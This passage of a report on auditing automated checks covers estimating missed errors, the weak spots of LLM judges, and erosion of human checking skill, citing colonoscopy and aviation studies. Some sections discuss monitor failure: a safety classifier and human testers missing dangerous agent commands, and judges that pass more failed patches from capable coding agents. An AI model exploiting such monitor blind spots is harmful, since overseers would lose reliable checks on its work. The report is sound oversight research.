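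Medical researchers call this verification bias. It doesn't affect precision, because precision depends only on the flagged items. Bianchi and colleagues measured the precision of their checker for published AI papers by having people review all 316 problems it had flagged in 60 papers. Those reviews couldn't reveal what the checker had overlooked, so the team planted 90 errors in 15 papers to measure detection. But planted errors can't show how many real errors a tool is missing, so an organisation also needs evidence about the items the tool passed.

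The first requirement is to keep the items the tool discards. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that an error rate calculated only from the items a system keeps leaves out any errors among those it discards. It argues that nobody should mark a run as complete before auditing what the system dropped. One code-review system it describes favours keeping findings, because it treats wrongly dropping one as worse than wrongly keeping one. Its developers measured detection on a benchmark with 1,505 known answers, but in use its filter keeps no list or count of what it removes.

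### Auditing a random sample of passed items

The most direct solution is to have people examine a random sample of the passed items. Suppose they examine 300 of the 9,200 and find no errors. If 1% of the passed items were faulty, a sample of 300 would contain no faulty items only about 5% of the time, so the true share is probably below 1%, which could still mean up to about 92 faulty items. In general, when a random sample of n items contains no faults, the 95% upper limit on the share of faulty items is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three."

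With 319 confirmed hits and at most 92 misses, the tool's detection rate is at least 78%. The tool could still be missing faults even if the sample is clean. If 56 of the 9,200 items were faulty, about one sample in six would contain none of them. Lowering the limit to 20 misses would require people to examine about 1,380 passed items without finding a fault.

*TensorBound* (2026) reports an audit of this kind. The researchers used an AI model to screen candidate reports of one type of bug in the software that compiles and runs AI models, and the model excluded most of them. Two people labeled 600 of the excluded reports without seeing the model's decisions or each other's labels, then resolved their disagreements. Four of the 600 described real bugs of the right type, which scales up to an estimated 45 missed bugs, with a 95% interval from 14 to 111. The published figures imply that the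 researchers had found 264 bugs, so they had detected about 85% of the total, with an interval from 70% to 95%.

The researchers had set a much less demanding pass mark in advance, which required them to show that at least 95% of the exclusions were correct. The model excluded roughly 6,750 reports, so a 5% error rate would have meant about 340 missed bugs, more than the number found. A filter that detected only 44% of the bugs could have passed. When errors are rare, auditors should therefore convert the share of correct exclusions into a detection rate.

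The auditors make mistakes too. If they flag 10% of sound items, as the people in the earlier example do, they will report about 30 false problems in a sample of 300 and only one or two real ones, so somebody else has to confirm each report. If they detect only 70% of faulty items, finding nothing in the sample is compatible with about 131 misses instead of 92. Hiding the tool's verdict and mixing in some flagged items should help, because auditors who know that the tool passed every item have little reason to check carefully.

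### Sampling some groups more heavily

Misses are seldom spread evenly. They may be concentrated among items that scored just below the tool's threshold, or in a kind of work that is new since the last test. Examining more items from such a group gives a more precise estimate for the same effort, provided that the calculation allows for the uneven sampling:

estimated misses = sum over all groups of (passed items in the group × faulty items found ÷ items examined)

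For example:

| | Just below the threshold | All other passed items |
|---|---|---|
| Passed items | 1,200 | 8,000 |
| Items examined | 100 | 200 |
| Items represented by each one examined | 12 | 40 |
| Faulty items found | 4 | 0 |
| Estimated misses | 48 | 0 |

An analyst who forgot the weights would scale up the 4 faulty items found in 300 to an estimate of 123 misses among the 9,200. If the first group really contained 42 misses and the second 14, this design would have a standard error of about 31 misses, compared with 41 for a simple random sample of the same size. For a fixed total sample size, the standard error is smallest when each group's sample is proportional to the group's size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the group's expected share of faulty items.

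Sampling one group more heavily leaves more uncertainty about the others. Finding no misses in 200 of the 8,000 ordinary items is consistent with up to 120 misses in that group alone, which is more than the limit of 92 from the simple sample. Heavier sampling makes sense when the organisation has good evidence about where misses occur, or when misses in one group would do far more harm. A simple random sample is better for ruling out misses where nobody expects them. With either method, every passed item needs some chance of selection. In Claude Code, for example, an audit of only the commands that the classifier had approved would leave out harmful file edits, which never reach the classifier.

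Reviewing items that the tool passed also corrects some of the errors it missed. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments in SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. When staff reviewed only the cases that the AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with a weaker AI and 21 with one that found every detectable error. When staff also carried out ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 25 jurisdictions reached it with the weaker AI and 27 with the stronger one, so the result depended less on how good the AI was. A weakness of the combined arrangement was that flagged cases received no further review if the first reviewer failed to correct the error.

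### Comparing what two checkers find

If a second checker examines the same items, the overlap between the two sets of finds gives another estimate of the misses. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a fifth of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a fifth of all the fish. For two checkers,

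estimated number of faulty items = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers provides a test of the method, because each tester saw exactly one dangerous command and the true total is therefore known. So does Dong's experiment with errors planted in 140 scientific datasets, which a rule-based program and a language model both checked:

| | Testers and classifier | Program and language model |
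|---|---|---|
| Found by the first | 143 | 92 |
| Found by the second | 937 | 65 |
| Found by both | 137 | 45 |
| Estimated total | 978 | 133 |
| True total | 1,053 | 140 |
| Estimated misses by both | 35 | 21 |
| Actual misses by both | 110 | 28 |

For the dangerous commands, the method estimates 35 joint misses, when there were actually 110. It also puts the classifier's detection rate at 96%, when the true rate was 89%. A standard 95% interval for the number of joint misses runs from about 15 to 80, so someone who didn't know the true number would have had no warning that it was higher.

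The formula assumes that the checkers err independently. It applies the testers' detection rate on commands the classifier blocked to all dangerous commands, but as described earlier, the testers did much worse on the ones the classifier missed. This positive dependence makes the method underestimate the number of dangerous commands that both the testers and the classifier missed. The odds that a tester blocked a command were 3.1 times as high if the classifier had also blocked it, and multiplying the estimate of 35 by this ratio gives the correct 110. In real use, nobody can calculate the ratio, because it depends on the unknown number of joint misses. An organisation can only try several values, such as 2, which would give 70 joint misses, or 5, which would give 175.

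The estimate for the scientific datasets was much closer, perhaps because the program and the language model worked so differently. If an organisation instead runs the same model twice and both runs catch the same 85 of 100 faulty items, the formula gives 85 × 85 / 85 = 85, and the estimate omits the 15 that the model can't recognise. Two different checkers can also miss the same errors, as in Gan and Gan's example of a human reviewer and a second model that both rely on the same incorrect reference material. A reviewer who sees the tool's verdict before judging is not an independent checker either.

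False alarms raise the estimate, because a false alarm from only one checker increases that checker's count without increasing the overlap. Someone therefore has to confirm each find before the formula is used. If the finds are confirmed and the checkers tend to catch the same errors, the estimate is best read as a minimum, so it can show that a tool misses too much but not that the tool is good enough. Auditing a random sample of the items that both checkers passed avoids having to assume that the checkers are independent.

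### Correcting the flag rate

An organisation that has already tested its tool can estimate the number of faulty items without examining any new ones. It puts the tool's own detection rate D and false-alarm rate F into the correction given earlier, known as the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true share = (share flagged − F) / (D − F)

Tool B flags 8% of items, so the formula gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 3.75%, which is correct. The difficulty is that F has to be very accurate:

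| False-alarm rate | Specificity | Estimated share of faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 3.75% |
| 7% | 93% | 1.3% |
| 9% | 91% | −1.3% |

When errors are rare, most flags are false alarms, and the formula subtracts these to estimate how many flags are real. Raising F by two percentage points cuts the estimate by about two-thirds, and raising it by four makes the estimate negative. The detection rate matters much less. If D were 75% instead of 85%, the estimate would rise only to 4.3%.

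If staff examine every flag anyway, it is better to divide the number of correct flags by 0.85. Here, 319 / 0.85 gives 375 faulty items, with no need for F. Rogan–Gladen is useful when nobody verifies the flags, which is common when language models, called LLM judges, grade the answers of other AI models.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the formula to such judges and add a confidence interval. With t for the estimated true share, p for the share flagged, n for the number of items the tool checked, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of faulty and sound test cases, the standard error is approximately

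√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²·F(1 − F)/n₀ + t²·D(1 − D)/n₁ ] / (D − F)

Suppose the organisation measured Tool B's rates on 200 faulty and 200 sound cases. The estimate is then 3.75%, with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points, so the true share could be almost zero or twice the estimate. Uncertainty about F accounts for 96% of the variance, and measuring F on 2,000 sound cases instead of 200 reduces the margin to 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest. For Tool B, their rule gives between six and seven sound cases for every faulty one.

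In their simulations, intervals based on a judge's uncorrected verdicts almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They then estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two answers. The corrected intervals were again reliable but 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

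People had to label answers to measure the judge's error rates, so they could have estimated the true share directly from those labels. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared on Chatbot Arena would have given a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone, although a judge did on an easier benchmark. Under their condition for improving on human labels alone, a judge that is equally accurate on faulty and correct items must be right at least 85% of the time, even when half the items are faulty. The condition is stricter when errors are rare, and Tool B doesn't meet it at a base rate of 3.75%.

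### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by D − F, called Youden's J. J is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that flags faulty and sound items equally often. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the method assumes D is larger than F. Even when this holds, a small J magnifies every error in the measured rates. If J is 0.2, an error of 2 percentage points in F changes the estimate by about 10 points.

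In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. When Fiedler corrected both scores with the same error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points worse, with an interval from 49 to 19 points worse. When he measured the error rates separately for each model, the interval no longer wrongly ruled out Gemma being more accurate, but it ran from 64 points worse to 53 points better.

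A judge's error rates can depend on whose work it is judging. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) lists several known biases of LLM judges, including preferences for longer answers and for answers from the judge's own model family. A single pair of error rates may therefore be right on average but wrong for a particular group of items.

Too few labels can also make the correction useless, as when it gave Ravikumar negative rates for films. On Amazon's toy catalogue, where he had more labels, the corrected rates ranged from 44% to 65% and the uncorrected rates from 49% to 61%, so toys remained the catalogue with the most invented titles. Even there, he kept the uncorrected rates as his main results.

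### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) also combines many automated verdicts with a few human ones, but it doesn't divide by J. Suppose people label a random 500 of Tool B's 10,000 items. The tool flags 42 of them (8.4%), while people find 19 faulty (3.8%). The tool's flag rate is therefore 4.6 percentage points too high in the sample. Subtracting 4.6 points from its flag rate of 8.0% for all items gives an estimated fault rate of 3.4%.

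A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and adjusts it only as far as the tool's accuracy justifies:

estimate = human share in sample + λ × (tool's share of all items − tool's share in sample)

The estimate does not use the tool's results when λ is 0, and it is the same as PPI when λ is 1. The best λ shrinks towards 0 as the tool gets worse, so a useless tool does not make the estimate worse. If 16 of the 42 flagged items and 3 of the 458 passed items were faulty, the best λ would be about 0.37, and the estimate would be 3.8% + 0.37 × (8.0% − 8.4%) = 3.65%.

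PPI++ is closely related to the weighted audit. Taking 16/42 of the 8% of items the tool flagged, and 3/458 of the 92% it passed, also gives 3.65%. An organisation that audits flagged and passed items separately and weights the results already uses the tool's verdicts about as efficiently as PPI++ does.

For Tool B, with a true share of 3.75% and 500 randomly chosen labels, the methods have these margins of error:

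| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.6 percentage points |
| PPI | 2.1 percentage points |
| Human labels alone | 1.7 percentage points |
| PPI++ | 1.4 percentage points |

Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both less precise than an estimate that ignores the tool, and PPI++ is somewhat more precise. The gap can be much larger with a poor judge. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, estimated how often people preferred one model's answers to another's, using human labels for 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan–Gladen, which is almost uninformative for a rate that must lie between 0 and 100%.

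PPI++ estimates can still be wrong. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly ranked Gemma above Qwen but estimated the difference at 15 points when it was 4.8, and the interval excluded the true value. Lee and colleagues also object that PPI becomes biased if the base rate has changed since people labelled the sample. Rogan–Gladen remains valid in that case as long as D and F haven't changed, which helps an organisation that can't label new items every month. If the organisation can label a fresh random sample of current work, the objection no longer applies, and PPI++ doesn't need D and F to have stayed the same.

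### Telling fewer errors from a tool that has stopped seeing them

Both error rates can change after a test. The supplier may update the tool, or the work may change while the tool stays the same. Suppose that Tool B's flag rate falls from 8% to 6%. This looks like good news, but there are at least three possible explanations:

| What changed | Confirmed faults among flags | Faulty items missed | Expected in an audit of 300 passed items |
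|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (8% flagged) | 319 | 56 | 1.8 |
| Faulty items fell from 3.75% to 1.25% | 106 | 19 | 0.6 |
| Detection fell from 85% to 32% | 119 | 256 | 8.2 |
| False alarms fell from 5% to 2.9% | 319 | 56 | 1.8 |

Checking the flagged items is enough to recognise the drop in false alarms, because the number of confirmed faults stays at 319. It can't reliably show whether the tool is missing more faults or faults have become rarer, because staff would confirm similar numbers in the two cases (106 and 119). The audit of passed items can, because it would typically find about eight faults if the tool was missing more and one or none if faults had become rarer. A test on 40 cases with known errors would also separate the two, because the tool would catch about 34 if its detection rate was unchanged and about 13 if it had fallen to 32%.

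The test cases have to come from current work. Many monitoring systems run the tool repeatedly on one fixed set of labelled cases. This can detect a change in the tool but not a change in the work, because the results on the old cases will stay the same however many new errors the tool misses. Gan and Gan therefore recommend repeating the test on new cases and looking for a fall in d′.

In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three language models judge whether patches from 35 versions of a coding agent solved 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, then compared their verdicts with the benchmark's tests. The judges accepted a larger share of the failed patches from more capable agents. For one judge, GPT-6 Sol, this miss rate ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent. On the same problems, miss rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than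 for the others. The judges hadn't changed, so retesting them on a fixed set of old patches would not have revealed the higher miss rates.

OpenAI found errors in the benchmark's tests, and these could distort the comparison. Li had another model examine 175 patches that failed the tests but that most of the judges had accepted. The model disputed the test result for 23% of them, but no more often for capable agents than for weak ones, so wrong test results don't seem to explain the trend. No independent engineers have reviewed the patches yet, and the comparison can't prove that greater capability causes the misses.

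If the same pattern holds in ordinary use, an organisation that upgrades its agent and keeps the same checker could see fewer faults and a lower catch rate at the same time. Suppose the old agent produced 400 faulty changes, and the checker caught 60% of them (240) and missed 160. The new agent produces only 240 faulty changes, but they are harder to recognise, so the checker catches a third of them (80) and still misses 160.

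Old error rates are also a poor basis for correcting new results. Li used the judges' error rates on one version of an agent to correct their scores for the next. The average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 percentage points to 19.5, and the correction made the estimate worse in 59 of 60 comparisons. Li recommends having people or tests check both versions' current output on the same tasks. With 80 such tasks, adding the judges' verdicts through PPI++ narrowed the interval only from 14.9 to 14.2 points, so the judges did little to reduce the number of labels needed.

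Small repeated tests will miss gradual drift. With 100 faulty and 100 sound cases each time, Tool B's d′ has to fall by about 0.7 before the difference between two tests exceeds the margin of error. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, that means detection falls from 85% to about 62%. Combining several tests reveals smaller changes but takes longer, so an organisation should also run a larger test whenever the supplier updates the tool or the work changes noticeably.

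A change in the auditors' standards can also look like drift. *One note in three* (2026) examined notes written by three AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write the record. The share of notes flagged as containing an error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. An organisation can check for this by mixing some items from earlier audits into each new one without telling the auditors. If the auditors now find faults in old items that they previously passed, at least part of any increase in errors found in the new items comes from the auditors.

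## Keeping people able to check without the tool

When a tool fails or stops catching errors, somebody has to check the work until the tool is repaired. Emergency plans usually give this job to the people who did it before. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why they may no longer be able to do it. Taking over an industrial process requires manual skill to steady it and cognitive skill to work out what has gone wrong. Experienced operators bring the process to a new target level in a few smooth steps, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct. These skills fade without use, so a once-experienced operator who has spent years watching an automatic system may perform like an inexperienced one.

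Checking depends mostly on cognitive skill, which may fade faster than manual skill. Gan and Gan cite a review that found that skill decayed faster on cognitive tasks than on physical ones. They also cite a study that found that airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control better than the thinking that manual flight requires.

### The colonoscopy study

The closest evidence about checking comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software ran only on some days, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

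Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. The 19 doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

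An observational study like this one can show that the rate fell, but not why. The rate is a share of all patients, not just those with adenomas, so it also depends on who comes to the clinic. Suppose 40% of patients had adenomas at first, which would mean the doctors detected adenomas in 71% of those patients. The rate would fall to 22.4% if detection dropped to 56%, but also if detection stayed at 71% and only about 32% of patients had adenomas.

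The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But more than a third of the records lacked a reason for the examination, and the mix of patients may well have changed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the rate. He also questioned whether such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

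With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had it, although this difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload or fewer adenomas would explain why both later rates were low. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the AI may partly make up for a decline that it causes. If so, randomised trials have overstated its benefit, because the doctors in those trials may have been performing worse than usual when they worked without it.

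The drop also varied between clinics. The rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the clinic where it had been highest, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% where it had been lowest. Unusually high results tend to move back towards the average on their own, which may explain why the rate fell most at the clinic where it had been highest. It doesn't explain the overall decline across the four clinics, because they weren't chosen for having had an unusually good three months.

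### Replies and later studies

In a reply to the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe the change as "skill reallocation". Doctors who can leave spotting growths to the AI may pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel surface or deciding what to do about the growths. They argue that this becomes unsafe when a clinic doesn't preserve the skills it would need without the AI. Budzyń and two co-authors responded that their study was designed to generate hypotheses, not to settle the question.

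A Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
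|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors' last rate was about the same as their first. But they had gained more than a year of experience in between, which could have hidden some loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval excludes a lasting drop as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

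The two results are compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, so any habit of waiting for its marks could have worn off, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

A three-year Japanese study is closer to the Polish arrangement, because half of the examination rooms had AI throughout. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found that detection without AI did not decline. But a letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that doctors found more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The letter suggests that AI may draw attention to tiny growths at the expense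 of dangerous ones. A rate that counts every patient with an adenoma equally would not reveal such a shift.

These studies justify testing for a decline, but not assuming that one will happen. Gan and Gan propose an experiment that could identify the cause of any decline. Teams would receive a checking tool in random order and take regular tests without it. Some teams, chosen at random, would also get extra training. If detection without the tool fell only in the teams that had no extra training, lost practice would be the likely reason.

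### Why a better tool can leave a weaker reserve

An organisation whose staff are losing skill could pay for practice or training. Gan and Gan's model shows why it may have less reason to do so as its tool improves. The model measures skill in units of d′² and uses the additive benchmark described earlier for people working with a tool. For people who detect 50% of errors on their own at a false-alarm rate of 5%, one more unit of skill has these effects:

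| | Tool's own d′² | Detection now | Detection with one more unit of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool (outage) | 0 | 50.0% | 61.1% |
| Weakest tool | 2.25 | 72.0% | 78.7% |
| Middle tool | 6.25 | 91.1% | 93.5% |
| Strongest tool | 16 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The extra skill raises detection by 11 percentage points during an outage but by only 0.1 points while the strongest tool is working. An organisation that expects this tool to work most of the time therefore gains little from paying for the skill.

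Gan and Gan then simulated organisations that decide in each period how much routine work to leave to people as practice and how much separate training to buy. Each organisation minimises the total cost of practice, training and missed errors. After the tool has worked for a long time, the results are:

| | Weakest tool | Middle tool | Strongest tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine work kept for practice | 100% | 31% | 0% |
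| Detection while the tool works | 86.8% | 91.1% | 99.3% |
| Detection when an outage begins | 75.0% | 50.0% | 21.5% |
| After 5 periods of outage | 77.1% | 69.7% | 62.6% |
| After 10 periods of outage | 77.8% | 74.6% | 71.5% |

These are model outcomes, not measured rates. In the model, people with no training in the task would detect 12.6% of errors, so the organisation with the strongest tool has lost most of its human checking ability when an outage begins. It recovers because it immediately starts training people again.

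This organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears all the harm from missed errors. Over a long simulated history, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weakest tool. But during outages it misses 41.3%, while the other misses 23.0%. Organisations that bear only part of the harm keep even less skill. With the middle tool, an organisation that bears 30% of the harm detects 23% of errors at the start of an outage, compared with 50% for one that bears all of it.

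The size of the gap depends on numbers that Gan and Gan chose for illustration. In their example, people lose 15% of their skill per period without practice or training, and a working tool has a 3% chance of failing in the next period. Outages last about eight periods on average, and errors are no more common during them. The 21.5% is also a worst case, because it assumes a long time without outages beforehand. If people forgot more slowly or practice cost less, the organisation would probably keep more skill.

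The direction of the result depends on broader assumptions. Human skill has to add evidence even while the tool works, because if skill mattered only during outages, a better tool wouldn't by itself make it less valuable. Additional evidence also has to have diminishing returns. In the model, this is always true at a false-alarm rate of 5%, but below about 2.3%, skill and a weak tool can make each other more valuable. If using the tool taught people to recognise errors, they might not lose skill at all.

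### How large the reserve has to be

Training that starts when the tool fails can't help with decisions that people make before they have learned anything. Suppose that an organisation needs a skill level of 1 during an outage, that people lose 10% of their skill per period, and that new training first helps four periods after the outage begins. If the organisation starts with exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before help arrives. To still have 1 at the fourth decision, it must start with

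1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

If a share q of skill remains after each period and training takes L periods to help, the starting stock of skill must be the required level divided by q^(L − 1).

Suppose the requirement is to detect 50% of errors at a false-alarm rate of 5%. An organisation that only just meets this requirement when the outage begins will detect 41% by the fourth decision. To stay at 50% or above, it has to start at about 60%.

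The buffer can be smaller if people are already in training. In the example, new staff who added 0.1 units of skill per period would exactly replace what the others lost, and a starting stock of 1 would be enough. Doing the checks by hand during the outage may also restore some skill. An outage that lasts only one period requires no buffer, so two tools with the same average uptime can need different buffers.

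If every organisation in the model must keep enough skill to detect 50% of errors during any outage, the two with the weaker tools have no extra costs, because they already keep that much skill. Costs rise by about 15% for the organisation with the strongest tool. They are still about a third lower than those of the organisation with the middle tool, so the need for a reserve of skill is no reason to reject the strongest tool.

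### Other ways to get through an outage

Human skill is only one way to prepare. Here are the options for the organisation with the strongest tool, whose people would detect 21.5% of errors when an outage begins:

| Response | Detection at the start | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Accept 20% false alarms instead of 5% | 50.6% | Time to deal with the extra alarms |
| Switch to a backup as good as the weakest tool | 53% | A backup that doesn't fail at the same time |
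| Do both | 81% | Both of the above |
| Keep more human skill in advance | 50% | About 15% higher costs |
| Suspend the work | No errors get through | Work that can wait |

Accepting more false alarms requires no preparation, but it creates extra work just when the tool is unavailable. In 10,000 items with 100 faulty ones, people would catch about 29 more errors and raise 1,485 more false alarms. Under the cost rule described earlier, this is worthwhile if a miss is worse than about 51 false alarms.

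A backup tool helps only if it keeps working when the main one fails. Two tools that run on the same cloud service may go down together, and two built on the same language model may start missing errors at the same time if the work changes. An organisation should therefore test the backup under the conditions that would disable the main tool.

When a checking tool fails, the simplest response is often to suspend the work. A software company can usually delay a code change for a day, but a crew can't suspend a flight in progress. Somebody also has to notice the failure, which may take an audit or a test if the tool still returns verdicts.

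### Practice requirements for reactor operators and pilots

Some regulators set a minimum amount of practice. US federal regulations (eCFR) require operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts per quarter to keep their licences active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they can resume. Gan and Gan add that every operator takes an annual operating test and practises certain emergencies each year, on a simulator where necessary.

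American airline pilots need at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days. Some evidence suggests that recent practice matters. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Pilots who fly more often may differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that practice caused the better performance.

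An organisation that asks reviewers to practise without a tool should record how much of this practice they do. In 2013 the Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to build more manual flying into their operations and training, citing an increase in handling errors. In 2016 the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the agency was poorly placed to determine how often pilots flew manually. The number of takeoffs and landings a pilot makes doesn't show how much they fly by hand in between.

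An equivalent rule for checking could require reviewers to do a minimum amount of work without the tool and take a regular test, with supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. Gan and Gan recommend basing the minimum on the detection rate the organisation needs, not on a number of hours. A reviewer who approves 200 sound items without the tool may learn little about recognising faulty ones. Simulations with planted errors and feedback may teach more in less time. In medical education, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some skills.

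### Testing people without the tool

A test of readiness should resemble the outage the organisation is preparing for. If a server failure takes the tool down, reviewers will face ordinary work. But if the tool fails because the work has changed, they'll face unfamiliar cases, and a test on familiar ones will overestimate how well they cope. During the test, reviewers should have the information and time they would have in a real outage, and the organisation should record how long each decision takes.

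People may still perform better in formal tests than in everyday work. Having them work without the tool on randomly chosen days, as the Polish clinics did, gives a more realistic measure of their skill and lets them practise. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend such periods and want clinics to report performance with and without AI separately. On those days, though, the tool can't catch errors that reviewers miss. An organisation can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the tool's verdict after they have decided. This also gives them immediate feedback, although the drawbacks of recording first judgements, described earlier, still apply.

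Repeated tests can also measure how fast skill fades. Suppose people's d′² is 2.46 units above that of untrained people, and this gap falls to 1.79 after three periods without practice. They have then kept about 90% of their skill through each period. When people do practise between tests, Gan and Gan suggest regressing each score on the previous score and on recorded practice and training. Random error in the previous score makes skill appear to fade faster than it does, so they recommend scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for error in the other.

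The middle organisation in the model would lose about 0.37 units in a period without practice or training, which is less than half the standard error of a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases. Organisations should therefore combine results from many reviewers or compare tests that are further apart in time.

### When a human reserve isn't worth paying for

An organisation may not need a reserve of human checkers for outages if it can safely suspend its work or has a backup tool that meets the requirement. Practising without the tool takes time from other work and loses some of the speed the tool was meant to provide. Spending the money for practice on making the tool more reliable might prevent more errors. In the model, the organisation with the strongest tool misses fewer errors overall even though it does no routine practice. If an error does the same harm whenever it occurs, a large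 reserve may therefore cost more than it saves.

Preserving human skill is also not worth the effort when people were never good at the task. The testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. A company that kept its staff at that level would still let most of those commands through during an outage, so it would do better to stop the agent until the classifier was working again. People also lack the skill to meet very strict requirements. Detecting 99% of errors without the tool, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, would take 6.3 times as much skill as the middle organisation has.

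The argument for a reserve is stronger when work can't wait and errors during an outage could be catastrophic. It is also stronger when nobody knows how likely an outage is, because a minimum standard doesn't depend on that probability. A policy based on average losses is especially risky if someone can choose when to introduce errors. If an attacker waited for the strongest tool to fail, people would have to check without it, and the share of errors missed would rise from 8.8% to 78.5%.

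Even an organisation that suspends all work during outages needs some people who can recognise errors without the tool. They must provide the reference verdicts for the tool's test cases and audit the items the tool passes. This may take far fewer people than checking every item by hand, but if they lose their skill too, the organisation will have no reliable way to find out if its tool has stopped working.

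## Auditing another organisation's automated checks

Outside auditors, regulators and company boards seldom run an automated check themselves. They have to judge claims about it, such as "the tool detects 95% of fraud", usually from people who chose the tool or sell it. They should ask for the following evidence, starting with the error class, because they can't interpret an error rate without knowing which error it refers to.

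| | Evidence | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Error class | What makes an item faulty, how serious is the fault, and by when must the check catch it? |
| 2 | Both error rates, with counts | How many faulty items did the tool flag, out of how many? How many sound ones, out of how many? |
| 3 | Source of the cases | Do they come from current work, past catches, planted errors or invented examples, and who decided which were faulty? |
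| 4 | Human baseline | How did people do on the same cases, and with what workload, time limit, instructions and base rate? |
| 5 | Audit of unflagged items | How many randomly chosen passed items did someone examine, and how many were faulty? |
| 6 | Record of overrides | How often did staff reverse the tool's verdicts, in which direction, and how long did they spend on each one? |
| 7 | Testers | Who chose the cases, ran the test and paid for it, and could they have withheld a bad result? |

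### Claims that supply only part of the evidence

Few organisations can answer all seven questions, but an auditor can often put limits on a missing figure. Suppose a benefits agency reports a detection rate of 95% and no false-alarm rate. Its logs show that the tool flagged 3,000 of 100,000 claims, so the false-alarm rate can't be much above 3%. That sounds low, but the number of honest people the tool accused depends on how much fraud there was:

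| Fraudulent claims | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 2,525 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 2,050 | 68% |
| 2,500 | 2,375 | 625 | 21% |

Investigating a random 100 of the 3,000 flags would show roughly which row is right.

A percentage reported without counts may rest on very few cases. By the rule of three, a tool that caught all 20 faulty items in a test could still miss up to about 15% of them in use.

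A low override rate could equally mean that the tool is accurate or that staff approve whatever it suggests. Organisations often present it as a sign of accuracy, so the auditor has to compare it with an independent check of the flags. If that check finds that 40 of every 100 flags are wrong and staff reverse only 2, at least 38 wrong flags are getting through.

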